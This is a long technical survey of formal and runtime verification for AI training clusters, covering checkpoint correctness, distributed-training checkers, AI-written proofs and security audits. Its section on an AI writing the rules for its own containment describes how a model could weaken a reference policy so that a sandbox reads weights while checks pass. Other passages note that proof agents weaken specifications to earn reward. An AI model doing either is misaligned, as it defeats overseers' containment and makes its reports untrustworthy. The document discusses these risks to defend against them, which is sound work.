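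Quota programs should keep running when they read a malformed record, but whether they then allow a request should depend on what they are checking. Google plans to let requests through when Service Control can't complete a check. That is sensible for a limit on GPU hours but dangerous for permission to read model weights, where the system should refuse the request. A formal model should treat the two kinds of check separately.

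Restarts need the most testing at full scale. After a power failure, thousands of workers may try to load checkpoints from the same storage at once. If the controller marks them as dead because loading is slow and restarts them, the cluster could get stuck as EC2 did. Random delays and a limit on simultaneous restarts reduce this risk. A worker's health check also shouldn't fail just because storage is slow.

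Unlike DynamoDB, a training job can usually stop for an hour without cutting off any customers, so the control software can freeze all changes and call an engineer when it finds an inconsistent state. The command that stops a job should not depend on the scheduler or the job controller, since either may have failed.

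## Checking training code that changes quickly

A job controller can do the same work for years, but researchers keep rewriting the training code that runs under it. A new model may bring new kinds of layer, a new number format or a new way to divide the work among GPUs. A training job also combines the researchers' own scripts with a framework and many libraries, owned by several teams that each release changes on their own schedule. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which half of the dependency bugs in such software showed up in a different component from the one that caused them, and another in which 24.3% of 1,000 bugs in four frameworks gave wrong results without a crash.

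Engineers also can't expect a result to match the expected number exactly, because rounding depends on the order of operations. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in training, has no value between 256 and 258. A program that adds 1 to 256 and then adds another 1 gets 256, but one that adds the two 1s first gets 258. Dividing a sum among more GPUs changes the order, so two correct programs can give different results.

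### Software without a specification

In *Specifications Don't Exist* (Galois, June 2025), Mike Dodds argues that nobody can write a precise and coherent specification for most software. Engineers know how to verify a compiler, so verifying a large one such as GCC would be "merely expensive". They couldn't start on a web browser, because nobody can define exactly what a browser should do. Dodds finds that useful specifications are usually mathematically simple and easy to reason about, describe behaviour at a clear boundary, have the agreement of designers and users, and change little when the system does. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and small operating-system kernels have specifications like this, and they are also the best-known successes of formal verification.

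A training program as a whole is poorly suited to formal methods. Its purpose is to produce a good model, which nobody can define mathematically, and researchers change the program because they don't yet know what works. Some of its parts are much better suited. Loading a checkpoint must return exactly the state that the job saved, and this rule stays the same when a new architecture changes the list of saved arrays. An access rule that lets only the production job read the weights doesn't depend on what the weights compute. A scheduler's interface is a less clear case. The K2-Horizon controller's three operations could stay the same for years, but its developers still had to decide what should happen after repeated failures.

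Checking even the simple checkpoint rule can reveal errors. Wen and colleagues compared each worker's state just after a save with its state after a restart, bit for bit, and found five problems that had raised no error. In one, the optimizer for the language model GLM-5.3-Flash did not restore its step count. After the restart, the loss differed by up to 3.7% from its value in a run without a restart. Normal variation between such runs never exceeded 0.02%. Stable interfaces also make checks easier to maintain, so the ShardStore team waited for a component's interface to settle before modelling it.

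### TrainVerify: one device as the specification

The division of work among GPUs also has a stable meaning. However engineers divide a model, the result should equal what a single, impossibly large GPU would compute. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, use this as their specification. Their tool takes the model written for one device, *f*, and the plan for many devices, *g*, and tries to prove that

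∀x. g(x) = f(x)

Both versions cover a complete training step, including the loss, the gradients (the corrections to the weights), the update, and summary figures such as the overall size of the gradients.

TrainVerify turns each version into a graph. The nodes are operations, such as matrix multiplication, and the edges carry *tensors* (arrays of numbers). It replaces the numbers with symbols that can stand for any real number. It also records which pieces in *g* correspond to each tensor in *f*, since the pieces may need to be joined side by side or added together. The solver Z3 then looks for values that make the two versions produce different results.

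Suppose a layer multiplies a row (a, b) by a column (c, d):

y = ac + bd

Two devices share the work. Device 0 holds a and c and computes r₀ = ac, while device 1 holds b and d and computes r₁ = bd. An all-reduce then gives both devices the total:

y₀ = y₁ = r₀ + r₁

The plan is correct if y₀ and y₁ always equal y. The solver searches for values where ac + bd ≠ ac + bd and finds none. If a programmer forgets the all-reduce, device 0 keeps y₀ = ac. The solver then searches for values where ac ≠ ac + bd, which is true whenever bd ≠ 0. With all four numbers set to 1, the right answer is 2 but each device has 1. Training would continue without a crash, because 1 is a valid number in a tensor of the right shape.

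The rows in the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 have 16,384 numbers, far too many for the solver. But every element of a matrix product follows the same formula with different inputs, so TrainVerify can check much smaller tensors instead. The smaller tensors must still have compatible shapes, and every sum must keep at least two terms, because a missing addition wouldn't show up in a sum with only one. Lu and colleagues prove on paper that the result extends to the full shapes if each operation applies one formula at regular intervals across its input. Operations that don't, such as looking up a word in a table, need special treatment.

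A long chain of layers would still overwhelm the solver, so TrainVerify cuts both graphs into stages at matching points. For each stage, it assumes that the inputs agree and proves that the outputs do. If every stage passes, the full graphs agree too. Because each proof assumes that its inputs agree, TrainVerify can check the stages in parallel.

| Model | GPUs in the plan | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
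| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 512 | 0.5 hours |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 512 | 7.5 hours |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 8,192 | 47 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 2,048 | 31 hours |

The DeepSeek plan is the same size as the official one but divides the work differently. The proof time depends on the number of layers and pieces, not on tensor size. Two days is too long for a team that changes its plan every day, but it is short compared with weeks of training. The proof runs on a 48-core machine with a terabyte of memory instead of a cluster.

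Lu and colleagues also recreated 14 real bugs from three frameworks in plans for the smallest Llama 3 model. TrainVerify caught each one within a minute, but they chose the bugs from categories the tool covers, so the result doesn't show what share of all bugs it would catch. In one case study, from NVIDIA's training framework Megatron-LM, the code multiplied the loss by the number of GPUs sharing a long text to offset a later division by that number. Under one setting, the later step divided by the number of tokens instead, which left the gradients too large.

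### What the proof takes for granted

A mistake in the single-device model will go undetected, because that model is the specification. The proof also assumes that the hand-written symbolic definitions are right, and that the *kernels* (the programs that run on the GPU) and the communication library compute what those definitions describe. It does not cover errors in managing memory buffers.

A proof that assumes exact arithmetic can miss updates lost to rounding. Wen and colleagues found a job that updated bfloat16 weights directly, with a learning rate of 0.000005. Of the sampled weights that a step should have changed, 92% kept their old value, yet the loss looked normal. Near 0.02, for example, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.0001 apart, so rounding cancels a much smaller update. A proof over real numbers would accept this job because all of these weights change in exact arithmetic.

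Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues argue in *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) that TrainVerify is too slow and needs records of how tensors correspond, which many frameworks don't keep. Their tool, Scalify, compares two versions of a graph by applying meaning-preserving rules until they match, and reuses its results for identical layers. It verified the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 within minutes and found five previously unknown bugs in Amazon's frameworks. It can reject a correct plan if its rules can't show that the two graphs match, so engineers may have to investigate false alarms. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) compares implementations of one model in different frameworks.

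### Rules inferred from good runs

Some errors, including those caused by faulty hardware, appear only when a job runs. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents TrainCheck, which checks whether a job follows a set of rules during training. Its main example is BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model trained on 384 GPUs. Each GPU in a group held a slice of the large layers but a full copy of some small ones. A bug limited the gradients of these small layers on only the first GPU, so the copies gradually diverged. BLOOM's developers didn't notice for 10 days.

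TrainCheck inferred the violated rule, that the copies stay equal, so the researchers didn't have to write it. It runs trusted example programs and logs their library calls and a *hash*, or short fingerprint, of each weight tensor. It then generates candidate rules from templates, such as "these two values stay equal" or "this call always happens during that one". It keeps a candidate only if it can find a condition that separates the cases where the rule held from those where it failed.

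In the example runs for BLOOM, the rule that weights are equal failed 38 times for every time it held, because most of the tensors compared were not copies of each other. A filter based on frequency would have discarded the rule, but TrainCheck found that it applied to weights the framework had marked as not divided. TrainCheck needed only two GPUs to find this.

TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 reproduced errors, all within one training step after the fault took effect. Detectors that monitored the loss and similar metrics caught two of the 20. TrainCheck missed two errors, including a checkpoint-saving bug that did not affect the training itself. Comparing the saved state with the loaded state should catch that kind of bug.

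On programs without known bugs, TrainCheck's false-alarm rate was below 2% when the rules came from five or six similar programs, and below 5% with two or three. Engineers may still have many reports to read. For one real bug, TrainCheck produced 100 reports, of which 52 were genuine. Many of the others came from peculiarities of the example program, such as a setting that always equalled 0.5, and were easy to dismiss. Checking 100 rules typically slowed training by less than 2%. But TrainCheck interferes with PyTorch's compiler and covers only Python code, so it is less useful for heavily optimized jobs.

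TrainCheck infers rules from what the examples did, whether or not anyone intended it, so if all the examples share a bug, it may infer the buggy behavior as a rule.

A team can also write a few obvious rules by hand. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes hash checks in large training runs, mainly to catch defective GPUs. In one run, arithmetic errors on a single machine pushed the size of the gradients to about a million. The checks also exposed software bugs, including ones that caused copies of the model to stop matching, as in BLOOM. *Silent Inconsistency in Data-Parallel Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes tracking how much losses and gradients differ between workers, which can reveal problems hidden by averaging over all workers.

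### Comparing a run with a trusted one

Engineers can compare new code with code they trust instead of inferring rules. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares one distributed training step with the same step on a single device. To estimate how much difference rounding can cause, it runs the single-device version twice, changing the second run's inputs by about the size of a rounding error. A much larger difference between the distributed and single-device runs suggests a bug. TTrace detected 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM. With one silent bug, the loss took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to differ by 3% from its value without the bug.

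*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares training runs bit for bit, with no tolerance for small differences. It fixes the random numbers, the data order and the choice of kernels so that two correct runs match exactly. The first mismatch is then strong evidence of an error and shows engineers where to look. In one ByteDance job on about a thousand GPUs, experts spent five days investigating an alert without finding the cause, which was a timing error in one kernel. The loss had first differed from that of a correct run at step 3,081, by 0.00001. OpGuard has helped diagnose 20 production bugs.

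Amazon's Plumbline covers more of the training process, from the data to the finished model. Wen and colleagues used it on five new models in three frameworks and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. They first found 29 of the silent ones by checking against a trusted reference. At least 16 were in runs that passed the usual test of training stably to the end.

One of these errors was the reverse of the missing all-reduce. Eight GPUs summed a gradient they had already summed, so some weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash received eight times the correct gradient. In another case, loading OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b swapped the rows and columns of some matrices. The matrices were square, so their shapes were still correct. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it fell and the run passed.

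To check a layer, Plumbline compares its gradient g with a reference gradient and computes the relative error

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

The layer fails if *s* is more than four times the measured noise. In the runs that Wen and colleagues examined, the highest *s* for a step without a known defect was 3.44 times the noise, and the lowest for a defective step that failed was 4.35 times. Both values are close to the limit, so another model may need a different limit.

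### When the architecture changes

The methods need different updates when researchers add a new kind of layer:

| Method | Source of the right answer | What engineers must supply |
|---|---|---|
| TrainVerify | Single-device model | A symbolic definition and a size-reduction rule for each new operation, then a new proof |
| TrainCheck | Example runs | Good runs that use the new feature |
| Plumbline's layer check | Independent implementation | A trusted version of the new layer |
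| OpGuard | Another run | A comparable run of the same model |

TrainVerify needs no new definitions when a change only alters the number or width of layers, or adds a layer built from the 35 operations it already supports. Those operations are enough for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Layers that use other operations need additional work, which Lu and colleagues call moderate. Switching frameworks may take more effort, because the tool needs a graph and a record of how the tensors correspond, which Megatron-LM doesn't directly provide.

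TrainCheck needs no mathematical definitions, but its coverage can fall without anyone noticing. One bug affected models that send each token to a few specialised subnetworks, and only one of 15 available tutorials trained such a model. Rules from the other 14 could not detect the bug. With TrainVerify, a missing definition prevents the proof, so the gap is obvious. For code that changes weekly, it makes sense to run TrainCheck or a one-step comparison continuously and reserve the full proof for the plan of a long training run.

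Plumbline also makes gaps visible. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no independent implementation in the standard library, so Plumbline left its layers unjudged instead of passing them.

### Where checking pays

A check is worth building if it saves more than it costs:

n · p · d · C > B

Here *n* is the number of runs that can use the check before a change makes it obsolete, *p* is the chance that a run contains the error, and *d* is the chance that the check catches the error. *C* is the cost of missing the error, and *B* is the cost of building and running the check. A stable interface raises *n*, while a simple reference raises *d* and lowers *B*.

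Ten days on BLOOM's 384 GPUs use about 92,000 GPU-hours. Suppose one run in 50 has an error that would waste that much, and a check catches 90% of such errors. The check then saves an average of about 1,700 GPU-hours per run. For a one-day experiment on eight GPUs, with the same chance of an error that wastes the whole day, it saves about 3.5 GPU-hours. A team can justify writing new checks for a run of BLOOM's size, but for the small experiment it should use only checks that already exist and take minutes.

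| Code | Cost of a missed error | Stability | Simple reference | Sensible check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving and loading checkpoints | Lost or damaged training | High | State before the save | Bit-for-bit comparison after every change |
| Access rules for weights | Theft of the model | High | Short reference policy | Proof before every change |
| Division of a long run among GPUs | Weeks of training | The plan changes, its meaning doesn't | Single-device model | Proof, plus checks during the run |
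| New layer in a short experiment | A day or less | Low | Sometimes | One-step comparison |
| Learning rate or mix of data | A weaker model | Low | None | Evaluation of the trained model |

New layers are the hardest to check, because errors are common in them and few reference implementations exist. Of Plumbline's 61 problems, 28 appeared in parts specific to one model. Amazon could check most of these models against implementations that others had released, but a company that designs its own architecture has to create the reference itself. Before a long training run, it should write a slow, simple version of each new layer for one device. An AI system could draft that version, but whoever writes it should work from the mathematical description rather than the fast code, because otherwise both versions may contain the same mistake.

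## Models and proofs written by AI

For most software, verifying the code used to take more work than it was worth. *Formal methods and the future of programming*, by the trading firm Jane Street, gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 25 person-years and about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. For 25 years, Jane Street had told people that it was not interested in formal methods. In June 2026 it announced that it was building a formal methods team, because AI coding agents had reduced the work needed for proofs and were also producing more code that needed checking.

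The agents improved quickly. When Anthropic's Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that it could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert as its "project manager". Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reported that by September 2026 Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Working largely on its own, it produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

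### What a proof checker can settle

AI lowers the cost of every step in verification, but a program can check some of the results much better than others:

| Step | What AI can do | What a program can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a model from code | Draft the model | Whether logs from the code match it | Which features and failures to include |
| Choose the requirements | Suggest candidates | Whether the model meets them | Whether the system needs these or others |
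| Find the extra invariants that a proof needs | Try many candidates | Whether they hold and imply the requirement | Nothing |
| Write the proof | Write millions of lines | Every step | Whether to trust the checker |
| Repair the proof after a change | Rewrite the parts that fail | Whether the old requirement still holds | Whether the requirement should change |

The extra invariants are needed because a proof can't visit every state, as TLC does. Instead, it uses a condition I that holds at the start, that no permitted step can break, and that implies the requirement:

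Init ⇒ I

I ∧ Next ⇒ I′

I ⇒ Safe

Here Safe is the requirement and I′ is the condition I after the step. For the lock shared by two processes, Safe means that A and B never write at the same time. This is too weak to serve as I. Suppose A is writing but the lock is marked free. Safe holds in this state, but B could then take the lock and start writing too, which would violate Safe. The system never reaches this state, but the proof needs a stronger condition to exclude it. The stronger condition adds to Safe that the lock is free exactly when neither process is writing.

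Finding these conditions by hand is often the hardest part of a proof. AI can guess them freely because the checker rejects wrong guesses, but the checker does not reject a badly chosen Safe. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human work went into statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

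Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest published project, a collaboration with the startup Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries by *fuzzing*, or running them on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Claude turned the fuzz tests into specifications, so the proofs relied on requirements that already existed.

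According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover 239 fuzz-test entry points. They show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can try only a tiny share of them.

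OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One bug, in the XML parser libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a buffer.

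"Does not crash" is a simple requirement and nearly the same for every library, so there was little risk of stating it wrongly. But it is also weak, because a checkpoint loader that put every number in the wrong place could still satisfy it.

Claude proved more in smaller parts of the project. It proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. The project also produced an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows Python's semantics. This interpreter matched the standard one on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs, and the roughly 850 mismatches were all known edge cases.

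The proofs don't cover multithreading, libraries that a program loads while running, or faulty hardware. They are also limited to code compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few servers use. That limit may not remain for long, because *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar proof for a Linux program on x86, the most common server design. The lack of support for multithreading is a more serious gap for AI infrastructure, since controllers and checkpoint writers do many things at once.

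### Signal's encryption code

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) applied Google DeepMind's system to harder requirements, using it to verify `libsignal`, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. One agent writes the specification in Lean with guidance from people. Other agents then search for proofs on their own. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's small core program, the kernel, checks it against the specification that people approved.

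*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) presents proofs of several properties, including that someone who steals a user's current keys can't read earlier messages and that a conversation can become secure again after such a theft. The proofs apply to the unmodified code of a library that implements the protocol, compiled for Arm processors. They are about 6.5 million lines long, though the paper says only that they exceed three million.

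People still have to trust about 26,000 lines containing the specification and a description of the processor's behavior. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need about 130 hours to get through them. The method is practical only because nobody has to read the proofs, which would take more than 16 years of full-time work at the same speed.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the verified program is small and uses the library for one-to-one conversations. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, the proofs leave out group chats, the phone apps, key generation and leaks through timing or similar side effects. The proofs exposed no new flaws in the parts they covered. The agents also had unusually clear requirements because cryptographers had studied Signal's design for years, and a new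 job controller would have nothing comparable.

### Two Raft libraries

To verify a concurrent system, engineers can have AI prove facts about a design and then test whether the code follows it. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) applies this approach to two widely used versions of Raft, the protocol that Microsoft adapted for its Confidential Consortium Framework. One version belongs to etcd, the database in which Kubernetes stores the state of a cluster. The other comes from the software company HashiCorp. The work had five steps:

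1. Claude Fable 5.2 read the code of each library and wrote a TLA+ model. The engineers told it which features to include and which scenarios to check, and made one refinement themselves.
2. The engineers reviewed the safety properties by hand.
3. They ran the real libraries in Antithesis's testing system and used trace validation to check that the models allowed what the code did.
4. They ran a model checker on the models and attempted proofs. Testing, model checking and proof attempts each exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the models.
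5. They fixed the bugs, refined the models and repeated the process until the proofs succeeded and every test run matched.

The finished proofs show that Raft never has two leaders in the same term, that later leaders keep every committed entry, and that no two machines apply different entries at the same log position. The etcd model includes membership changes, the part of the protocol where Microsoft's framework had its voting error.

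These results hold only for the repaired designs and the features in the models. The link to the code is also weaker than in the Signal project, because it was tested rather than proved. Antithesis sells testing, so it has a commercial interest in a method that combines proof with testing. But the company is right that the alternatives don't yet cover this kind of software, since both the Anthropic and DeepMind projects model only single-threaded machine code.

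The study also suggests that AI could help maintain models. The etcd project already had a TLA+ model for trace validation, but it had gone out of date. TLA+ users have had trouble keeping models consistent with changing code since the first AWS projects, and doing so will take less work if AI can rewrite a model after each release.

### Sixteen fixes to an agent toolkit

Anthropic used a much quicker method on its own Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize the toolkit's code in Lean and sometimes in TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs, including race conditions. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) recounts the case, which started the surge of interest in TLA+ that September.

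Finding bugs this way doesn't require a perfect specification. Even if Claude misread half of the toolkit, an engineer can confirm each reported bug in the code. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) makes the same point about testing, which produces a bug report a person can understand and check. A claim that no bugs remain is much harder to check, because a mistake in the definitions or in the model of the machine can undermine it. Keles wants people to name the properties proved about software instead of calling it "formally verified".

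### Proofs of weak statements

Suppose an AI system has to write and verify a program that finds the largest number in a list. In simplified Dafny, it might produce this:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums, result)  { result >= 0 }

method Max(nums) returns (result)
    ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{ result := 0 }
```

The verifier has to prove the requirement in the `ensures` line. The program returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7, and the verifier still accepts the program, because `MaxCorrect` requires only that the result isn't negative. A correct version would require the result to be in the list and no number in the list to be larger.

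This example comes from *Verified but Vacuous*, in which Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often verified programs have such problems. They reproduced an earlier system that writes programs through Dafny, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the model, and ran it ten times on each of 164 short programming tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% of those had an `ensures` line that referred to a separate specification.

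The 1.9% overstates the problem, because a useful requirement can also be written in the `ensures` line. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` line at all, so the verifier had checked basic matters, such as whether the program finishes, but not whether its answer was right. Most answers were right, since 92.6% of all the programs passed the basic tests. The system was copying an example in its prompt that had no `ensures` line, so better instructions might help a great deal.

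Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which rejects any component whose `ensures` lines don't refer to the specification. On two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from the tests. On the second set, 1,316 programs were verified and passed the tests, but only 535 also passed checks of the specification, which included running it on right and wrong answers. A correct program can therefore have a specification that would also accept wrong programs.

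*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that about 9% of the specifications in a manually inspected sample of successful results were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original.

AI-written models of existing systems can also fail to match the code. *SysMoBench* (2025) tests whether AI can write TLA+ models of real code, from a simple operating system lock to distributed databases. Tolmach and Klaus report that TLA+ models written by the leading AI systems scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code. When asked to model etcd's version of Raft, Claude returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Antithesis worked on the same library, and its trace validation is designed to catch this kind of mistake.

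A statement can also be true because its conditions are never met. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI system that had to formalize the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the claim became provable.

The checkpoint invariant has the same weakness, because it applies only once a manifest exists. An engineer should therefore also use TLC to check that the model can reach a state with a published manifest.

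Tolmach and Klaus, whose company Runtime Verification does this kind of work for clients, conclude that the bottleneck is now writing specifications rather than proofs. The evidence supports them, although the benchmarks use short tasks and mostly older models. Even a perfect AI prover could not determine whether a scheduler's queue should serve jobs strictly in order, because that depends on what users want.

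### Whether partial checks still make sense

Cheaper proofs would address only one of Jackson and Wing's two objections to the cost of full verification. By their estimate, proof accounts for ten of every 11 units of the total cost. Even if proofs were free, the specification, which accounts for the other unit, could still cost more than a project can afford.

Engineers can now prove that single-threaded code meets a clear requirement, instead of only searching it for errors. The index in ShardStore would be a good candidate, because its reference model already defines the right answers. But engineers would still describe only the parts of a system with a known risk, because somebody has to read and agree to every description.

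Tests and model checkers also remain useful before a proof because they find design errors quickly and return a short counterexample, while a failed proof attempt may mean only that the AI has not found the proof yet. They can also catch errors in a proof's assumptions. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the proof did not cover.

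Proofs of compiled code need frequent repair because every new release changes the instructions. The published projects show that AI can write a first proof, but they provide much less information about how much work it takes to keep one valid for years.

### When the AI writes the rules for its own containment

An AI company may want to use its best model to verify the cluster that trains that model or its successor. The specification is then a greater danger than the proofs, because an independent checker can verify the proofs no matter who wrote them.

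In the example of the weights bucket, the reference policy Q allowed only `train-prod`. Suppose the AI writes the reference policy instead and repeats the mistake in the live policy P:

Q_AI = W ∧ (p begins with "train-") ∧ (n = "vpc-train")

Q_AI is identical to P, so P ∧ ¬Q_AI has no solution. The solver correctly reports that the live policy meets its specification, but the sandbox can still read the weights.

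Even an AI that isn't hostile might weaken the statement it is supposed to prove. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to do this instead of finding the bug. A hostile AI's changes would be harder to notice, because it could choose a weakness that looks like a reasonable simplification.

People should write or at least approve the main requirements, and the AI should not be able to change them afterwards. DeepMind's system has a rule of this kind. The gate should reject shortcuts, such as Dafny's `{:axiom}` marker, which lets a program skip a proof. The checker also needs scrutiny. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code that allowed a false proof, though the flaw was not in the kernel.

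Engineers can also test the reference policy by planting faults. If they give `train-sandbox` explicit permission to read the weights and the check still passes, the reference policy is wrong. Or they can write a second reference policy without seeing the first and have the solver compare the two. Here it would return a request from `train-sandbox` that the two policies treat differently, and a person can judge one request more easily than a page of formulas. Having another AI do the review is less reliable. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications.

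Omissions are the hardest errors to catch. A network model without the InfiniBand links may look complete to anyone who doesn't know the cluster well. The list of machines, links and credentials should therefore come from inventory systems that the AI can't edit, and people should compare it with the physical cluster.

The contained AI can still help by searching for ways out, because engineers can test every path it reports. If it reports none, that is weak evidence that none exists.

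## Formal results as evidence in security audits

Customers and governments seldom inspect a company's security themselves, so they rely on auditors. An auditor who receives a solver's report of "no violation" needs to know what question the engineers asked, which configuration they checked and when.

### What the common schemes examine

| Scheme | What an assessor examines | Place for formal proof |
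|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Whether a company's security controls are well designed and, in a Type 2 report, whether they worked over a period of months | Not required, but an auditor may accept it as evidence for a control |
| ISO 27001 | Whether the company has a working system for managing security risks | Same as for SOC 2 |
| FedRAMP | Whether a cloud service meets the US government's list of controls | The catalogue behind the list has optional items for formal models, but the standard baselines leave them out |
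| Common Criteria | Whether one version of a product meets its stated security requirements | The top two of seven assurance levels require formal models |

A SOC 2 auditor usually works from samples. The auditor might pick 25 of the year's 500 permission changes and confirm that someone approved each one. If a single change exposed the model weights, the sample has a 5% chance of including it, and even then the auditor may see only that a manager approved it. A solver covers every request that the policies allow, but it can't establish whether the company reviews changes or removes the accounts of people who leave.

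Common Criteria requires much more mathematics. At level 6, the developer has to supply a formal model of the product's security policy, and at level 7, a formal specification and design as well. But the certificate doesn't cover how a customer uses the product, so a storage system certified at level 7 could still be set up to let a sandbox read a bucket it shouldn't.

Existing security rules for dangerous industries rely on similar checks. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven US compliance frameworks, including ones for nuclear, chemical and health care companies, and sketches three for AI developers. In comparing those three, it lists audits, inspections, vulnerability scans, incident reports and government penetration tests, but no formal proofs. Existing standards may also fit AI clusters poorly. The Foundation for American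 Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats these sites as a separate class because they hold so much value and are targets for both foreign states and sophisticated insiders. The draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) from NIST, the US standards agency, analyses the gaps and makes basic recommendations.

The clearest published case of formal results in an audit is Tiros, the network analyser that AWS uses to produce evidence for payment-card audits. Auditors can easily use a result showing that no path leads from one network to another, because they would ask about this anyway.

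### Proofs about the boundary between virtual machines

AWS also offers proofs to its customers. Its virtual machine program Firecracker runs the Lambda and Fargate services. Engineers check parts of it with Kani, a tool that turns Rust code into formulas to check every input within set bounds. They have checked the virtual devices through which a guest (a customer's virtual machine) sends requests to the host, and the code that limits the guest's disk and network traffic. The checks are published with Firecracker's source code, so an outsider can rerun them. They don't cover the rest of Firecracker or the operating system beneath it.

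The Nitro Isolation Engine has much more extensive proofs. It is a small Rust component beneath the main *hypervisor*, the software that runs several virtual machines on one server. The engine controls the tables that determine which parts of the server's memory each virtual machine can reach. Other parts of the hypervisor can get access only through a small set of calls to the engine. AWS announced it in December 2025 and made it generally available in June 2026 on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor, according to InfoQ (2026).

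Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, lists what AWS has proved. The verified calls do what their specifications require, without memory errors or crashes. No unauthorized party can read or change a guest's private data. The confidentiality proof uses a form of noninterference, which in simplified form is

s ≈ t ⇒ step(s) ≈ step(t)

Here *s* and *t* are two states of the server that differ only in a guest's private data, and ≈ means that an observer can't tell them apart. If the observer can't tell them apart before a step, it can't afterwards either. The proof makes an exception for information that a guest is permitted to release. The strength of the proof depends on what the observer can see. An auditor should ask whether the observer in the model can measure time, since a real guest on the same server can.

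*Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) describes how the team wrote the engine in a restricted subset of Rust and defined that subset's meaning in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. They proved the main properties there and used Iris and Verus for the locks that coordinate processor cores. They also used Kani and property-based testing. The models and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to 330,000 in 2026. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, that is comparable to the verification of the seL4 kernel.

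Accounts of the coverage differ. Mulligan wrote that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". A later conference abstract by Chong, Dockins and colleagues lists only the core calls for managing virtual machines, guest power management, various utility calls and part of the handling of *aborts* (faults such as an attempt to use forbidden memory). The team still planned to cover PCI device management and the virtual interrupt controller. An auditor should rely on the abstract's narrower list. The lack of PCI coverage matters for AI because Graviton5 is a general-purpose processor, not an accelerator, and GPUs normally connect to a server as PCI devices.

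The proofs also assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly. Outsiders can already inspect some of the work. AWS has published a white paper and released AutoCorrode, its library for reasoning about Rust in Isabelle/HOL. The PLDI 2026 tutorial *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* let participants work on examples from the proofs. InfoQ (2026) reported in January that customers would be able to review the code and proofs, but when the engine became generally available, Saidi still described third-party access as a plan. By contrast, seL4's code and proofs are public. When its developers extended the confidentiality proof to 64-bit Arm processors, their announcement, *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*, linked to a list of the proofs' assumptions.

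Even a public proof would not establish which version of the software a particular server is running. *Attestation* can help. The hardware signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and a customer compares that fingerprint with an approved one before releasing a secret, such as the decryption key for model weights. An auditor would want the company to show that the approved fingerprint belongs to the version in the proof.

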